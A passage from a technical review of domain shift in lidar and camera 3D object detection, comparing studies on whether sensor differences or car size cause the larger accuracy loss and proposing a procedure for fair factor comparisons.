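| PointPillars | 39.7 | 35.8 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| SECOND | 39.1 | 39.7 | 26.0 | 19.2 |
| PointRCNN | 37.5 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 46.3 | 46.2 | 26.1 | 17.7 |
| CenterPoint | 47.6 | 48.7 | 26.1 | 17.4 |

At 32 beams, three of the five detectors gain slightly, in line with the other two studies. CenterPoint gains 1.1 points at 32 beams but loses 21.5 at 40. Eight extra beams can't explain that difference, and neither can the width of the vertical field of view, which is 40° for both lidars (−30° to 10° for the 32-beam lidar and −25° to 15° for the 40-beam one). The 40-beam lidar has beam angles similar to those of the 64-beam lidar and presumably packs many of its beams into the narrower range that the 64-beam lidar covers. This layout seems to cause the detectors' losses.

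An increase in beam density alone does not have to hurt a detector. The beams in KITTI's full scans are about 0.43° apart on average, and deleting three out of every four widens the spacing to 1.7°. In LiDAR-CS, the average spacing is also 0.43° for the 64-beam lidar and 2.0° for the 16-beam one. Going from sparse to dense scans is a similar change in both datasets, but the KITTI detectors gain and the LiDAR-CS detectors lose. One possible reason is that a full KITTI scan contains every beam angle the detector saw in training, with new beams in between, while the 64-beam LiDAR-CS scan has a different set of angles from the 16-beam scan.

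The choice of detector affects the size of the loss, but it can't explain the contradiction between these two studies, because Eskandar and colleagues tested all five designs in the table. PointRCNN loses the least in the transfer from 16 to 64 beams, only 4.1 points, perhaps because it resamples every scene to the same number of points. Fang and colleagues, however, describe it as especially sensitive to a change of sensor.

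The two studies also differ in their scenes, scoring rules and training settings, and only one uses real scans rather than simulated ones. To narrow down the cause, a tester could delete three of every four beams from LiDAR-CS's 64-beam training scans, train a detector on the result and test it on the full scans. A gain would suggest that the beam angles caused the original loss, while the simulation, the scenes or the settings would be the likelier cause if the loss were large again.

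Splitting the change into difficulty and mismatch removes part of the disagreement. On Richter and colleagues' relative scale, the easier data from the better lidar adds 19 points and the mismatch takes away about 8. For CenterPoint in LiDAR-CS, the easier data adds 30.4 points and the mismatch takes away 60.6. Eskandar and colleagues' detectors also score lower on full scans than versions trained on full scans, though the difference is small for most of them. All three studies thus find that training on a different lidar from the one used in testing lowers accuracy, but they differ on whether a denser scan makes up for the loss.

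### Car size or sensor?

Wang and colleagues call differences in car size the primary obstacle to moving a detector between datasets. *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception* (Triess, Dreissig and colleagues, 2021) states that a change of lidar has a more severe effect than a change of weather or location, consistently across several tasks and models. Car size varies with location, so the two claims conflict if both are meant to hold in general. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also calls the sensor gap dominant, in its case for cameras.

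| Source | Factor named as largest | Evidence offered | What the evidence leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | car size | size corrections on five lidar datasets | real car size and the way annotators draw boxes |
| Triess and colleagues | lidar | a review of adaptation methods, with no figures for this claim | varies between the reviewed studies |
| Yu and colleagues | camera data | one transfer from simulated to real images | cameras, rendering, streets and vehicles |

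Triess and colleagues cite no study for their ranking. They also warn that the results they review are hard to compare because the papers use different datasets, tasks, class lists and metrics, and that the size of a domain gap depends on the model and task. They do report that learned adaptation methods that work well on camera images struggled with a change of lidar, and that only hand-crafted methods based on the geometry of the scans gave reasonable results. So the lidar gap was hard to close in 2021, but that doesn't establish how large it was, since changing SECOND's anchor size showed that a large gap can be easy to close.

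The task may also explain part of the conflict. Many of the methods in the survey are for segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every lidar point. Such a model doesn't predict boxes, so it can't misjudge a car's length and produce a box that falls below an overlap threshold. The lidar could well be the larger problem for segmentation, and car size the larger problem for detection.

DriveE2E is a driving benchmark built from digital copies of 15 intersections in Beijing. Yu and colleagues trained the camera detector BEVFormer on its simulated images. The detector scored 0.632 for vehicle detection on the same kind of images but 0.129 on nuScenes. A version trained on nuScenes scored 0.591 on that dataset. The difficulty loss is therefore 0.041 and the mismatch loss 0.462, so mismatch accounts for nearly all of the drop.

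Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences in the sensor data, such as image processing, compression and frame rate. But they configured the simulated cameras to match nuScenes, and the streets, vehicles and rendering also changed. They report no test that changes only one of these factors, and no score for the nuScenes-trained detector on the simulated data. A digital copy of some nuScenes streets with the recorded traffic would give a better test, because the places and road users would match and mainly the images would differ. Rendering flaws would still affect the result, though, and they are not a property of any camera.

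#### How the answer changes with the dataset pair

Wang and colleagues' own scores for PointRCNN can support either answer.

| Transfer | Score on source | Score on target | Target-trained score | Difficulty loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 68.9 | 12.3 | 67.9 | 1.0 | 55.6 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 67.9 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 46.7 | 7.5 |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 21.2 | 30.8 | 67.9 | −46.7 | 37.1 |

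The source drops from KITTI to Waymo and from Waymo to nuScenes are nearly equal, at 56.6 and 54.2 points. The KITTI-to-Waymo drop is almost all mismatch, most of it due to box size according to true-size substitution. Cars in Waymo and nuScenes are similar in size, and 86% of the Waymo-to-nuScenes drop is difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that nuScenes is hard because its lidar has only 32 beams. They also argue that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training, since the nuScenes-trained detector does better on some other datasets than on its own.

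A tester who looks at the source drop from Waymo to nuScenes could therefore blame the sensor, and one who looks at the mismatch loss from KITTI to Waymo would blame car size, but the two results don't contradict each other.

Eskandar and colleagues corrected both factors for the same detector on the same pair of datasets, which allows a more direct comparison. When PV-RCNN was moved from Waymo to nuScenes, tuning the anchor size raised its score for cars from 20.1 to 22.3, recovering 13% of the gap to a version trained on nuScenes. Training on scans with deleted beams recovered 21% of that gap. When the same detector was moved from Waymo to KITTI, tuning the anchor size added 31.2 points.

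The order of the two factors on nuScenes is uncertain, since the gains differ by only 1.4 points. The team also tuned the anchor on target data, which favours size, and deleting beams can't widen the field of view, which understates the sensor's effect. About two thirds of the gap would remain even if the two gains could simply be added together.

### Changing the model or the metric

In Embacher and colleagues' CamShift data, the domains differ only in camera position, so a comparison of detectors is easy to interpret. The table shows the mismatch loss in both directions and the increase in average position error on the subcompact images.

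| Detector | mAP lost on subcompact images | mAP lost on SUV images | Added position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 35.4 | 39.2 | 0.61 |
| PETR | 28.7 | 36.6 | 0.51 |
| DETR3D | 16.4 | 19.6 | 0.22 |
| BEVDet | 12.5 | 18.6 | 0.43 |
| BEVFormer | 10.3 | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| BEVFormer-S | 7.8 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

The detectors rank in the same order in both directions. Ranking them by position error changes the order only for DETR3D and BEVDet. BEVDet loses less mAP than DETR3D, but its position error grows by almost twice as much.

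A ranking of factors is less stable than this ranking of detectors. Suppose that rain lowered every detector's score by 15 points. On subcompact images, camera position would be the larger factor for three detectors and rain for the other three. On SUV images, camera position would be the larger factor for four of the six. Testing only BEVFormer would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only PETR, though each conclusion would be correct for the detector tested.

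In the results of *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, for example, urban roads and night reduce performance by about the same amount when averaged over models. For the BLIP-2 policy, urban roads reduce it five times as much as night does, but that difference depends on which change is applied first.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, show how much the metric can matter. They edited real images with a pedestrian near the car's path, either erasing the pedestrian or making the image look like night, and compared the paths that six driving models planned. For every model, the path moved farther on average when the lighting changed than when the pedestrian was erased. By that measure, lighting has a larger effect than the pedestrian, but a path can move a long way without becoming more dangerous.

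Measuring the distance to the pedestrian leads to a different conclusion. SimLingo's path changed in response to the pedestrian in more scenes than the other five models' paths combined, but the pedestrian's presence brought the path closer to them in 32 scenes and moved it farther away in only 13, so the frequent changes may not reflect caution. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, and the unfamiliar look of real images may have contributed to this behavior.

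### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. **Fix the question.** The tester chooses one domain pair, model, metric and baseline, and defines what each factor includes. Every factor then needs the same test scenes. In the VISTA study, a model trained in winter snow kept 98% of its performance after one change, against 65% for one trained in summer. But among the listed test conditions, only the swap of cars for animals differs from the winter training in a single factor, while the summer model also had to handle urban roads and night.

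2. **Check each edit.** Yang and colleagues ran a separate detector on their images. It found the pedestrian in all of the originals, in 8.5% after removal and in 89.9% after the change of light, so the first edit mostly worked and the second left the pedestrian visible. They also pasted the same kind of image patch onto empty road. This moved the planned paths by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, which limits how much of the effect could come from the editing itself.

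3. **Include cases with a known answer.** A correction should gain nothing where its factor is absent. Statistical normalization passes this test on LiDAR-CS, where it changed neither detector's score, but only trivially, because the average car sizes there are identical. A correction should also recover the whole mismatch loss where its factor is the only one. Re-rendering fails that test in CamShift, recovering between 1% and 82%.

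4. **Measure in both directions, adding and removing.** For two domains and one factor, the tester adds the factor to the source and removes it from the target, then repeats both with the domains reversed. If the factor ranks first in only one of these four tests, the ranking belongs to that test.

5. **Repeat the training.** The uncertainty that matters is that of the difference between two factors. If the tester trains each of two corrected models *r* times, and scores vary between runs with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is *s*√(2/*r*). With *s* = 2 points, it takes about 17 runs of each model before a difference of 1.4 points, like the one between density and size above, reaches two standard errors.

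6. **Predict a second result before measuring it.** Yang and colleagues registered their test in advance and then checked whether findings from one side of the road held on the other. The effect of light and the order of the models by planned distance carried over. The exact values did not, and neither did the finding on how the models respond to danger.

If two studies still disagree after this, the tester can test the differences between them one at a time, for instance by using one study's detector and training settings with the other study's data.

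### What a claim of dominance must state

Anyone who calls one factor dominant should name the domain pair and direction, the models, and the metric with its overlap threshold. They should also say whether they are dividing the source drop or only the mismatch loss among factors, and define "sensor", which means beam layout in LiDAR-CS, camera position in CamShift and image processing in DriveE2E.

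A claim that one factor is dominant should also include the effects of the competing factors, measured in the same way, and the uncertainty of the difference between the two largest. The tester should report how much performance drops when each factor is added to the source and how much it recovers when that factor is removed from the target. "Dominant" could then mean, for example, that a factor accounts for more than half of the drop by both measures. The tester should also list any untested factors and report how much of the drop remains unexplained.

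In this form, Wang and colleagues' strongest result would be that errors in box size account for 79% of the mismatch loss when PointRCNN is moved from KITTI to Waymo, measured on medium-difficulty cars at an overlap of 0.7. These errors include differences in how annotators draw boxes. Other factors could still account for more than 21%, because when factors make each other worse, the gains from removing each one separately can add up to more than the whole loss. Correcting the lidar alone might therefore also recover a large share.
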